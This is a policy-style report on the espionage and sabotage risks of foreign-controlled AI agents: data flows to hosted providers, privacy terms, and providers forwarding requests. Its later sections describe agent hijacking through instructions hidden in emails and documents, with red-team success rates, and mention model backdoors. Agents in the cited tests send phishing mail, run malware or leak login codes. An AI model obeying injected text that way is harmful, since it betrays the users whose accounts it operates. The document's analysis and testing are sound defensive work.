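# Foreign-Controlled AI Agents in Sensitive Institutions: Espionage, Sabotage, Bans and Verification

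## What foreign-controlled AI agents are and where they are used

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, accounts or files that carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision. It can search a mailbox, open documents on a shared drive, write a new document and send it to a colleague, while a chatbot only answers questions. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, so an institution elsewhere that wants an agent will usually depend on one of those two countries. Institutions in either country can also buy agents from the other.

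Governments worry about that dependence because an agent that reads a ministry's files could copy them for a rival state, and an agent that can change files or run commands could do damage on that state's behalf. The United States has already acted on a similar worry by barring certain Chinese and Russian technology from connected vehicles, which carry cameras, microphones and a permanent data link. How closely an AI agent's risks resemble those of a connected vehicle depends on who makes, runs and updates each part of the agent.

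### One task from start to finish

An official in a trade ministry might ask an agent for a two-page briefing on a visiting delegation, based on the past month's email and the team's shared folder.

The model is a large file of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a developer has set by training on enormous amounts of text. It takes in text and produces text, so it needs agent software to open a mailbox. This is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions and controls what text it receives. The agent software sends the model the official's request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to search the mail for the delegation's name. The software runs the search and returns the results, the model outputs a request for three files from the shared folder, and the exchange continues until there is a draft to save.

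An agent's permissions limit what it can read and do. It often works through an official's own account, which gives it access to everything the official can access, including much that is unrelated to its task. The agent software also keeps a memory between tasks, which includes names, preferences and earlier conclusions. After some months, this memory may amount to a fair summary of the official's work.

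A model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the agent software typically resends the earlier instructions, files and search results at every step. OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models, measures traffic in tokens, the fragments of text that models process (a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words). Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens, about as many words as a short novel, compared with about 3,500 tokens for a person typing. OpenRouter sorts agents from people by how an account behaves, so some of its "agents" have a person watching closely, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Input made up 99% of the tokens that agents used. Whoever runs the model therefore receives the emails and files themselves, many times over, and the finished briefing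 is a tiny part of the traffic.

People already give this kind of work to Chinese models. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) describes how Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai to manage a calendar, documents and email.

### Three arrangements

A foreign model can reach an institution in three ways, and they put different people in charge.

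| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who can change the software | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hosted by a foreign company | The foreign company, on its servers | The foreign company, at any time | The foreign company, or a government that can give it orders |
| Foreign open-weight model on the institution's own machines or a domestic cloud | The institution or its cloud provider | The institution or its cloud provider; the developer can only publish a new version | The institution or its cloud provider |
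| Domestic product built on a foreign model | The domestic vendor and whichever company runs the model for it | The domestic vendor, which picks the model and decides when to replace it | The domestic vendor or the company that runs the model |

The same model can appear in every row. *Red Lines* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with strong models that they both publish for download and sell as a hosted service. One of them, Moonshot, makes the Kimi models. A user can reach Kimi on Moonshot's servers (through its agent service Kimi Claw, for instance), download it, or use it inside an American product, so the question of whether Kimi is safe has no single answer.

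With a hosted agent, the user's material must go to the provider, even if the agent software is on the official's own laptop. The provider can also replace the model overnight, and the user may notice only slightly different answers. Access can also be cut off. Gordon (2026) reported the clearest recent case in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*: the US government briefly stopped foreign nationals, and some users abroad, from using two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. A ministry in Singapore or India that had built its work on those models would have learned that Washington could stop that work.

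An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that a company can run the downloaded file in a data centre with no outside connection, and that nobody can fully recall a file once copies have spread. The developer in Beijing cannot alter an offline copy or see what it processes. The institution must buy or rent the chips and pay for electricity and maintenance, which makes sense mostly for heavy users. Many American companies instead use domestic hosting firms so that their data stays in the country, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

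Self-hosting an open-weight model still carries two risks. The first is that any behaviour the developer trained into the model remains, and the institution has no full record of the training data to check. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The second risk is the agent software, a separate product from a separate maker, which holds the agent's permissions. CNAS describes how millions of users in China connected OpenClaw, a freely available agent program, to Chinese models in early 2026, and how China's large technology companies launched their own versions within days. If a ministry runs a Chinese model offline but installs agent software that updates itself from a foreign server, a foreign company can still reach the ministry's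 systems through those updates.

A foreign model is hardest for buyers to detect when it is inside a domestic product. In 2026, Cursor, a widely used coding tool from the San Francisco company Anysphere, released a model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that an outside user then intercepted a request and found an identifier containing "kimi". Cursor confirmed the connection within hours. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, Cursor had accessed Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI and trained it further to make Composer 2, and a co-founder called the omission "a miss". That account doesn't indicate that Moonshot obtained any customer's code. But customers with a rule against Chinese models could not have applied it to Composer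 2 because they did not know what it was built on.

Lindy, another San Francisco company, sells an assistant that manages email and calendars, which is close to the ministry's briefing task. NPR reported that in June 2026 Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese open-weight model, a change its chief executive announced. Who receives the email depends on where a vendor like this runs the model. If it downloads the weights or uses a domestic host, the email stays with domestic companies. If it buys access from the developer in China, the email goes to China even though the product has an American brand, and the assistant is in substance a hosted foreign agent.

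### What makes an agent foreign-controlled

An AI agent is foreign-controlled if a rival state can legally or practically direct an entity that makes, runs, updates or owns it. Legal direction means an order backed by a penalty. Practical direction means any other effective pressure, such as threatening a company's business licence or privately pressuring an executive whose family lives in that state.

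A company's nationality is a poor guide to foreign control. Imagine a firm incorporated in Singapore and mostly owned by a Californian fund, with engineers in Hangzhou and customers' data on servers in Frankfurt. Singapore's courts can order the firm to produce records, the Californian fund can replace the management, and the German authorities can seize the servers. But the engineers in Hangzhou write the updates, and Chinese officials can pressure them without involving anyone in the other three countries. The engineers' location therefore matters most for sabotage through an update. Whether they could also copy the stored data depends on whether they can log in to the Frankfurt servers, which company registers don't record.

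American lawmakers have so far used a simpler test, based only on who developed the model. Two House committee chairmen are investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. Their July 2026 letter to the delivery company DoorDash, quoted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), refers to models "developed by entities subject to PRC jurisdiction" (the People's Republic of China). This test puts a Kimi model running offline on an American company's machine in the same class as one running on Moonshot's servers, although Moonshot can read the traffic and change the model only in the second case. The letter also asks for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", which leaves room for finer distinctions.

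Downloaded and hosted models both count as foreign-controlled under the definition above, but a developer controls a downloaded model only until it publishes the file, while its control over a hosted model continues. A state that wants something new next year, such as a particular official's correspondence, can therefore ask the developer for it only if the model is hosted.

### Which institutions are sensitive

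An institution is sensitive when a rival state would gain substantially from reading its files or interrupting its work. Ministries, armed forces and intelligence services qualify mainly because of the information they hold, while operators of power grids, water systems and telephone networks qualify mainly because other activities depend on their services.

Contractors and suppliers belong on the list because they hold the same material. A shipyard's subcontractor has the drawings of the part it makes, a ministry's outside lawyers have its negotiating position, and a software supplier may have a working login to its client's network. A small contractor may have few security staff and a strong reason to buy the cheapest tool. When the House opened its inquiry in April 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National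 Security Risks* (2026) warned of dependence on Chinese models across the economy, the government and the "defense industrial base", meaning weapons makers and their suppliers.

The chairmen have written to Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash, none of which would appear on an ordinary list of sensitive institutions. But programmers paste their employers' code into Anysphere's Cursor, and Airbnb's bookings show where people sleep, presumably including some officials. Sensitivity depends on the material a company handles, and an agent with broad permissions carries material far from the institution that produced it.

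### How much American companies use Chinese models

The figures for American companies seem to contradict each other until one looks at what each of them counts.

Chinese models account for a large share of the tokens processed through OpenRouter. They averaged 11% of the tokens that US companies used there over the twelve months before February 2026, then stayed above 30% every week, according to CNBC figures reproduced in Human Progress' *Chinese AI models are gaining ground with US companies*. Gordon reported that the share was 57% in one week of July. Among all OpenRouter users worldwide, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens used in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

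Chinese open models receive less than 4% of US enterprise spending on AI models, based on two figures from a survey of 400 enterprise decision-makers. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, commissioned the survey in September 2026. Chinese models received 89% of the enterprises' spending on open models, and Kimi alone received 61%, according to *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网). But open models accounted for only 4% of enterprise spending on models, according to *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂"白嫖"中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026), from the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网).

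Few businesses pay for platforms that serve open and Chinese models, at least directly. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, tracks these payments. In Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, 5.8% of the businesses that spent anything on AI paid for such a platform in June 2026, and 96.4% of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The share paying for these platforms had reached 6.1% by July, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). These businesses were heavy users, and their median spending per employee was about 23 times that of the typical AI-buying business.

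So a small group of firms sends a great deal of cheap traffic to Chinese models while still paying American companies. Ramp calls its measure an imperfect proxy. It can overcount, because some firms on these platforms may use no Chinese model. It can also undercount, because a firm that pays for Cursor or Lindy appears as the customer of an American company, whatever model the product runs on. The undercount seems more serious here, since it hides the arrangement that buyers find hardest to see. None of the figures separates out defence contractors or utilities, and none covers ministries or armed forces, so they show how common Chinese models are in American business but not how many sensitive files those models process.

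Price is the main reason for this. By Gordon's figures, a million tokens of output in July 2026 cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Enterprises pay far less on average, about $0.70 per million tokens for closed models and $0.13 for open ones in the Menlo survey, probably because most agent traffic is repeated input, which providers sell at a steep discount. If the ministry's briefing took twenty requests of average size, it would use about 1.7 million tokens and cost $1.21 at the closed-model average or $0.22 at the open one. An organisation that ran ten thousand such tasks a day would pay roughly $12,000 a day for closed models or $2,200 for open ones.

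Several companies use Chinese models, in some cases to cut costs. Lindy's bill from Anthropic had exceeded its payroll, and its chief executive told NPR that DeepSeek was "just 10x cheaper". The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM and Kimi models the default for all its engineers and cut its AI spending by almost half, Phoenix reported. DoorDash gives Kimi what its technology chief calls "lower-level work". Airbnb, which has used Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, told Fortune that it runs only "a limited number" of Chinese models, all open-source and accessed through approved providers in the United States.

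For a ministry or contractor considering the same saving, the risk depends on what the agent can reach through its permissions, memory and connections to other systems. It also depends on who can direct the company that makes, runs or updates the agent, and whether that power continues after delivery. The third factor is how much of this the institution can check without relying on the maker's word.

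## How an agent could pass information to a foreign state

The company that runs a hosted agent receives its users' files during normal use. If that company answers to a rival government, the government may be able to get the files from the company's server without malware or a stolen password. How much data reaches that server, and how long it stays there, depends on whether an institution uses a hosted agent, runs a downloaded model itself or buys a domestic product built on a foreign model.

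### The path of a document

At each step of the trade official's briefing, the agent software assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model receives for that step, including files, earlier results and notes from memory. With a hosted agent, the software encrypts this context and sends it over the internet to the provider's servers. Encryption prevents others from reading the text in transit, but the servers must decrypt it before the model can use it.

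From then on the provider decides what happens to its copy. It can delete the text once the model has answered, or keep it to investigate faults, look for abuse or train later models. A foreign authority with legal power over the provider, such as the power China's intelligence law gives Beijing, could demand the stored records of past requests. It could also order the provider to copy one customer's requests as they arrive, even if the provider normally deletes everything. The ministry would notice nothing unusual, because there is no intrusion for its security team to find and the connection goes to an approved service during working hours.

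Providers' privacy promises mostly concern training and storage, so they cover only part of the risk. In *Data processing & security*, a help page for companies that build products on Kimi models, Moonshot AI promises not to train on customers' requests and not to store them persistently "for training purposes", which leaves room to store them for other purposes. Moonshot also screens requests automatically for prohibited content, but says the screening stores nothing. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, planned a stricter "no data retention" option, according to *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Even with such an option, the provider would still receive each request, and a customer abroad can't easily confirm that the provider deletes anything.

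If the ministry runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the context and logs stay on its network. *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), a guide from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, offers users of the agent program OpenClaw a hosted or a fully local open model, and recommends the local one for privacy. Some information still leaves when the agent uses outside tools. If the agent searches the web for a delegation's chief negotiator and then for a particular tariff line, the search company learns something about the ministry's plans. A foreign authority that controls the search company could get those searches. To get the files themselves, it would have to make the agent send them, for instance through a compromised update or agent hijacking (instructions hidden in material the agent reads).

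When a domestic product is built on a foreign model, where a customer's text goes depends on which host the vendor chooses. Databricks, an American data company, offers Kimi models through its own service, so the text should go no further than Databricks and its cloud suppliers. If the vendor instead sends the text to the model's developer or to a routing service such as OpenRouter, it can travel much further.

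Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics maker, saved requests that people sent to its MiMo models. The requests often came from agent software such as OpenClaw, and often through routing services common in the United States and Europe. Xiaomi then replayed them to Anthropic's model Claude to produce training data, sending more than 400,000 requests over 20 days in March and April 2026. The saved sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, although Anthropic had no indication that any were Americans. If one of those users had been using a domestic assistant built on MiMo, their text would have passed from the assistant's vendor to the routing service, then to Xiaomi, and then to Anthropic.

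### Kimi Claw

On 15 February 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi Claw, a service that sets up OpenClaw on Moonshot's own cloud servers and connects it to a Kimi model. Setup takes about a minute and requires no technical knowledge. The company's introduction to the service, *Kimi Claw* (2026), describes an agent that is always on, carries out tasks on a schedule, remembers past conversations and keeps up to 40 gigabytes of files. Moonshot therefore holds the agent software, the memory and the stored files as well as the context. A promise not to retain data would make little sense for this product, since customers pay for it partly because it remembers things.

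Customers can also use a feature called "Bring Your Own Claw" to connect an OpenClaw agent that already runs on their own computer. According to Moonshot AI's *Deploy OpenClaw in the cloud*, they install a Kimi plugin on the computer and can then talk to the agent through Kimi. This link is free, while the cloud version requires a paid plan. The agent may have broad access to the computer it runs on. The computer's files stay on the user's disk until a task requires them, but anything the agent then reads enters its context, which goes to Moonshot if the agent uses a Kimi model hosted there. If the agent uses another company's model, the user's messages and the agent's replies should still pass through Kimi.

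Moonshot's desktop program installs OpenClaw on the user's machine and, with permission, copies over the memory, chat history and work files of any OpenClaw agent already there, according to Moonshot AI's *Deploy Kimi Claw Desktop in One Click*. It also connects the new agent to a Kimi model and charges the user's Kimi account, so the model evidently still runs on Moonshot's servers. Moonshot AI's *OpenClaw and OpenClaw API* says that OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, "so you stay in control of your data". That is true of the program and the files on the disk, but not of the text that the program sends to a hosted model.

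The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, argued soon after the launch that services like this could pose a greater national security risk than TikTok if enough people adopted them. Its policy memo *Kimi Claw* points out that TikTok collects browsing behaviour and content preferences from a single app, while an always-on agent can access a user's whole digital life. IAPS also expects people who build their daily work around such an agent to resist later government restrictions.

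The point about depth is convincing, since an official's email is far more useful to an intelligence service than their taste in videos. Whether the total risk exceeds TikTok's depends on how many people use Kimi Claw and what they connect to it, and IAPS gives no figures for either. IAPS inferred from Moonshot's corporate structure, its privacy policy and Chinese law that data could be transferred to the Chinese state, but it did not observe any transfer. It asked US agencies to examine the service's data flows, especially those of "Bring Your Own Claw". This examination could establish which servers receive the data, but probably not what Chinese officials later request from the company.

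### Moonshot's privacy terms

When IAPS wrote its memo, the privacy policy on kimi.com named the provider as Moonshot AI Pte. Ltd., a Singapore company that Moonshot registered in July 2023, four months after its own founding in Beijing. The policy mentioned neither Singapore nor China. It allowed Moonshot to share users' information with affiliated companies for "internal administration" and to keep it for as long as its legal obligations required. The Singapore company could therefore have sent a user's files to Moonshot in Beijing without breaking its own terms.

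Moonshot now openly acknowledges the Chinese connection that IAPS had to piece together. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), which took effect on 4 August, names Beijing Moonshot Technology as the company responsible. Under the policy, which covers the Kimi Claw app, Moonshot stores personal information "within the territory of the People's Republic of China". It collects what users enter and what they receive, along with device identifiers and network addresses. The policy also lists situations in which Chinese law lets Moonshot process personal information without consent, including national security and "instructions from government authorities".

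It is harder to tell which terms protect a user in Washington or Berlin. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), in force since 12 November, apply only to users in mainland China, and everyone else must look for terms on kimi.ai. A help page on that site, Moonshot AI's *Data Usage and Sharing*, also states that data is stored in mainland China. But its text matches the page on kimi.com, and Moonshot may have copied it without adapting it for foreign users.

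Other Chinese companies offer their services through Singapore. Z.ai's *Privacy Policy* names Jingsheng Hengxing Technology Pte. Ltd. as the company responsible for individual users' data. Tencent's *QClaw Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers an agent that can browse the web and manage files, names Tencent Cloud International Pte. Ltd. A contract with a Singapore company may let a customer sue there, but it doesn't show who can log in to the servers.

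Unless a user writes in to object, Moonshot trains its models on their conversations after removing identifying details. The company promises not to train on data from its business plan. Removing names does little to protect a ministry, because a draft negotiating position is just as sensitive without the name of the official who wrote it. Moonshot's terms for mainland users forbid them to enter state secrets.

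### When the provider passes the data on

A provider can also send customers' material to other companies without the customers' knowledge. Anthropic found that over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. Moonshot sent the requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models.

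Anthropic assessed that one of these customers was probably affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The customer had loaded surveillance records of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside PLA facilities, and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Another customer, an engineer building a system for a large state-owned company, revealed internal code and working login details. DeepSeek forwarded requests in a similar way from selected users who reached its models through agent software such as Claude Code and OpenCode. One of these users, an IT operator working with data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry, sent requests containing working credentials for a government database.

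All these people believed they were using a Chinese service, but an American company received their material. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its evidence comes from its own records. China's internet regulator nevertheless took the accusations seriously enough to open an investigation into both companies, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*.

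The episode is the clearest demonstration so far that ordinary use of a hosted model can deliver military and government material to a company in a rival country, without anyone hacking the PLA or the Russian agency. The customer's question also revealed that somebody was watching a particular person and suspected them of something, which a hacker might not have learned from the Chengdu footage of streets and gates.

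Anthropic is open about the value of what it sees. It describes a researcher in a country where it doesn't offer Claude, who used the model to help write quarterly progress reports for a national research programme on toxins. It says that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" useful for defence against biological threats, and that AI providers can see things that governments can't. It also shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", but doesn't say whether it shared the PLA or Russian material. Officials in Beijing could reasonably draw the same conclusion about American agents that IAPS draws about Chinese ones.

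### Findings on DeepSeek's app

Regulators and security researchers have looked closely at the DeepSeek app, a chatbot without an agent's access to mailboxes and shared drives. Their findings concern the same path that information would take through an agent, from the user to the provider and beyond.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission began examining the DeepSeek app soon after it launched there in January 2025, and DeepSeek suspended new downloads in mid-February. In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had transferred users' data to companies in China and the United States without informing them or obtaining their consent. Text that users typed had gone to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the user experience, and it stopped sending the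 typed text on 10 April. The commission told DeepSeek to destroy the text it had already transferred, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

In February 2025 NowSecure, an American company that tests mobile apps, published an analysis of DeepSeek's iPhone app, which it had taken apart and run on a real phone. DeepSeek had switched off the iPhone's built-in safeguard against unencrypted connections, and the app sent some registration and device details unencrypted. Elsewhere the app used 3DES, an outdated encryption method, with a key written into the program, where anyone who took it apart could find it. These flaws would mainly have helped someone intercepting the traffic, since a government that can give DeepSeek orders doesn't need them to get the data. NowSecure advised organisations to remove the app, and suggested running the DeepSeek model on their own machines or through a host such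 as Microsoft.

In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in readable form. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it. The discovery confirmed that DeepSeek kept readable records of conversations, the kind of records an authority would ask for.

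None of the three reported that the Chinese state had obtained the data. The South Korean finding was about an undisclosed transfer between companies, NowSecure's was about poor engineering, and the exposed database looks like carelessness.

### What 200 agents send in a day

Suppose that 200 people at a ministry use hosted agents, and that each agent reads 150 items a day, averaging 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) each. If each item is sent only once, the provider receives 200 × 150 × 2,000 = 60 million tokens a day, or about 45 million words. Resending items would make the real traffic several times larger but give the provider no new information.

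As plain text, 60 million tokens take up roughly 240 megabytes, or 1.2 megabytes per person, which is smaller than many phone photos. A security team watching for unusually large transfers would have no reason to investigate.

Until recently, the amount of reading would have limited how much of this material an intelligence service could use. One day's material would take 375 people eight hours to read at 250 words a minute. A model could read all of it for $7.80 at $0.13 per million tokens, the average price that enterprises pay for open models in the Menlo survey. Much of it would be newsletters and meeting invitations, but at that price the collector would have little reason to filter them out first.

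The material an agent gathers is also better organised than a stolen archive. A thief who copies a shared drive has to work out which of thousands of files matter, while an agent has already chosen the relevant ones for its task. For the trade briefing, it might collect a draft tariff schedule, a legal opinion and an email about the minister's deadline for an agreement. Each could be fairly harmless alone. Combined with an instruction to prepare a fallback position in case the delegation refuses, they show what the ministry wants, how long it can wait and that it is prepared to settle for less.

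The official's questions also reveal what the ministry doesn't know, and few stored documents record that. The agent's memory adds contacts, habits and earlier conclusions. A provider that serves all 200 people can see which departments started working on the same subject in the same week.

### Evidence of espionage and the comparison with hacking

No public case shows a state using a commercial AI agent's provider to collect intelligence from an institution that uses the agent. In June 2025, a senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance network, but offered no public evidence for the allegation.

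Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, describes hackers who used Claude to break into technology companies and government agencies to collect intelligence. Anthropic suspected that a state sponsored them. The victims didn't need to be using an agent themselves, so the campaign provides little evidence about whether a ministry's own agent would pass information to a foreign state.

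No public case is known of an AI provider handing a customer's requests to a foreign government, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Hackers leave malware and strange logins on their victims' networks, which security companies find and report. A provider that hands over requests leaves nothing on the customer's network, and perhaps only a few people at the company and in the government would know. Few cases would therefore become public even if the practice were common. The lack of cases isn't evidence that the practice happens either, because there would also be none if no government had ever tried it.

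Ordinary hacking has a long public record and works even against institutions that use no foreign products. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a campaign by Russian-speaking hackers whom it connects to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. They took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute, and copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. A ban on foreign AI agents would not have prevented these thefts, because the hackers got in through phishing and stolen login tokens.

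Hacking and using an AI provider each have drawbacks for an intelligence service. Hackers can go after any target, but they have to get in, stay hidden and start again when they are discovered. A provider can supply information steadily without a break-in, but only from institutions that chose its product, and one proven case could ruin its business abroad. A careful service would probably save a provider for targets it can't easily hack. Those are mostly well-defended ministries and armed forces, which are also the least likely to let a rival country's company read their files.

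The provider route is therefore likely to matter most for contractors, local offices and individual employees, who handle some of the same material with less supervision. Some of them will use agents without asking permission. An employee who keeps work files on a home computer and connects its agent to Kimi Claw bypasses the ministry's purchasing rules, and the ministry's network monitoring will not show the connection. By early 2026, Meta and several other large technology companies had restricted OpenClaw on work devices, according to WIRED reporting cited by IAPS, but such restrictions don't cover employees' home computers.

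## How an agent could be turned against its user

An agent that reads a ministry's files can usually also send email in an official's name, edit shared documents or run programs, so someone who gains control of it can do damage as well as collect information. The company that hosts the agent can change or withdraw the service. An update can alter the agent software, and an outsider can hijack the agent through something it reads. The model may also carry hidden behaviour from its training.

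| Route | Who must act | Access needed | Does running the model locally remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hosted service changes or disappears | The provider, perhaps on a government's orders | The provider's own servers | Yes |
| An update alters the agent software | The software's maker, or someone who breaks into its systems | The channel that delivers updates | No, unless the institution also controls the updates |
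| An outsider hijacks the agent | Anyone who can get text in front of it | An email address, a shared file or a web page | No |
| The model has a backdoor or secret loyalty | The developer, one of its employees, or an outsider who corrupts the training | The model's training, before release | No, because the behaviour is in the downloaded file |

### Changes to the service or the software

The provider of a hosted agent can replace the model on its own servers with one that works badly or slants its answers, and it can do this to a single customer. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, worry about an attacker who swaps a developer's model for a corrupted copy. They propose a checksum as a defence, which is a short code that changes if anything in the model's file changes. An institution can compute a checksum for a model it has downloaded, but a customer of a hosted service never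 holds the file, and a provider that made the swap itself would vouch for the new version.

Withdrawing a service is easier still, as the US government showed in 2026 when it briefly cut off some foreign users of Anthropic's models. Banerjee and Aarne think the market mostly keeps AI services running, because providers lose revenue and customers during an outage. That is a good argument about accidental outages, but a government that orders a cut-off doesn't bear those losses and may choose the worst moment for the customer.

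Running a downloaded model locally solves both problems, but it doesn't protect the agent software. An update could add an instruction to copy certain messages to an outside address, or remove the step where the agent asks before deleting a file. The software can already open the mailbox, so the attacker doesn't need another password. The update could come from the maker or from someone who stole the maker's publishing login.

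An institution can close this route by reviewing each update before installing it, but reviews require skilled staff and delay security fixes. Customers of a hosted service like Kimi Claw can't review updates first.

### Hijacking by an outsider

An agent receives its user's instructions and the material it reads as one body of text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces agent hijacking to this lack of separation. If a visiting delegation sends a trade ministry an email containing a line addressed to the ministry's agent, the agent may treat that line as part of its task. The attacker needs no access to the model's developer or to the ministry's network.

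CAISI's first published experiments, in January 2025, used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model then among the most resistant available. The best previously known attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then wrote attacks specifically for this model, the best of which worked 81% of the time. Across five malicious tasks, including running a harmful program and sending phishing emails to everyone the user was about to meet, the average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. An attacker who can send many emails should expect a success rate closer to 80%.

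In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, on subjects from mathematics to security. In the hijacking tests, agents working in a simulated environment came across instructions meant to divert them from their users' tasks. Some of them sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, or passed on users' login details. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent body.)

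A ratio doesn't show how often an agent fails. An agent that fails twelve times as often as another could fail in 6% of attempts, which a careful institution might tolerate, or in 60%. Press accounts of the full evaluation give rates for some tasks. R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Neither figure is for R1-0528, so they don't explain the average of 12, but they suggest that the DeepSeek agents failed often in absolute terms. CAISI called the results preliminary and said its measurements had "methodological limitations", according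 to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on downloaded weights, so an institution that hosts them itself would have the same failures. Keeping the agent off the internet would make files harder to steal, but a hijacked agent could still delete or alter them.

American models also differ greatly in how well they resist hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Their success rate was 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. The attacks and tasks differed from those in the DeepSeek evaluation, so the two ratios aren't directly comparable. An attack that worked on a resistant model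 often worked on weaker ones too, so users of a weak model are exposed even to attacks designed for other models.

### Newer Chinese models

The DeepSeek result is now more than a year old, and at least one Chinese developer has done much better since. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI tested agents in a simulated office, with attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents. CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks for each model, and none of them ever hijacked GLM-5.2.

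CAISI then used an automated system to write new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one type of material, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. CAISI ran the American models with the additional safeguards that their makers provide to the public, but ran GLM-5.2 with none, as an institution hosting the model itself might. Those safeguards may therefore explain some of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models.

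Less public evidence is available for other Chinese models. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking included no hijacking results, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only how well that model attacks other systems.

Other researchers have found little difference between American and Chinese models under some conditions. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) placed several models in the same agent program, OpenClaw, and attacked them through the resources the agent used. The attacks succeeded 89.6% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 84.1% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 82.8% against Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), which tested DeepSeek's own agent software, recorded a complete hijack in only 5.6% of 14,560 runs. DeepSeek's nationality can't explain the gap between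 84.1% and 5.6%. The two tests used different attacks and different software around the model, so an institution learns little about its own agent from a score obtained with another combination of model, software and attacks.

### Why weakness isn't evidence of intent

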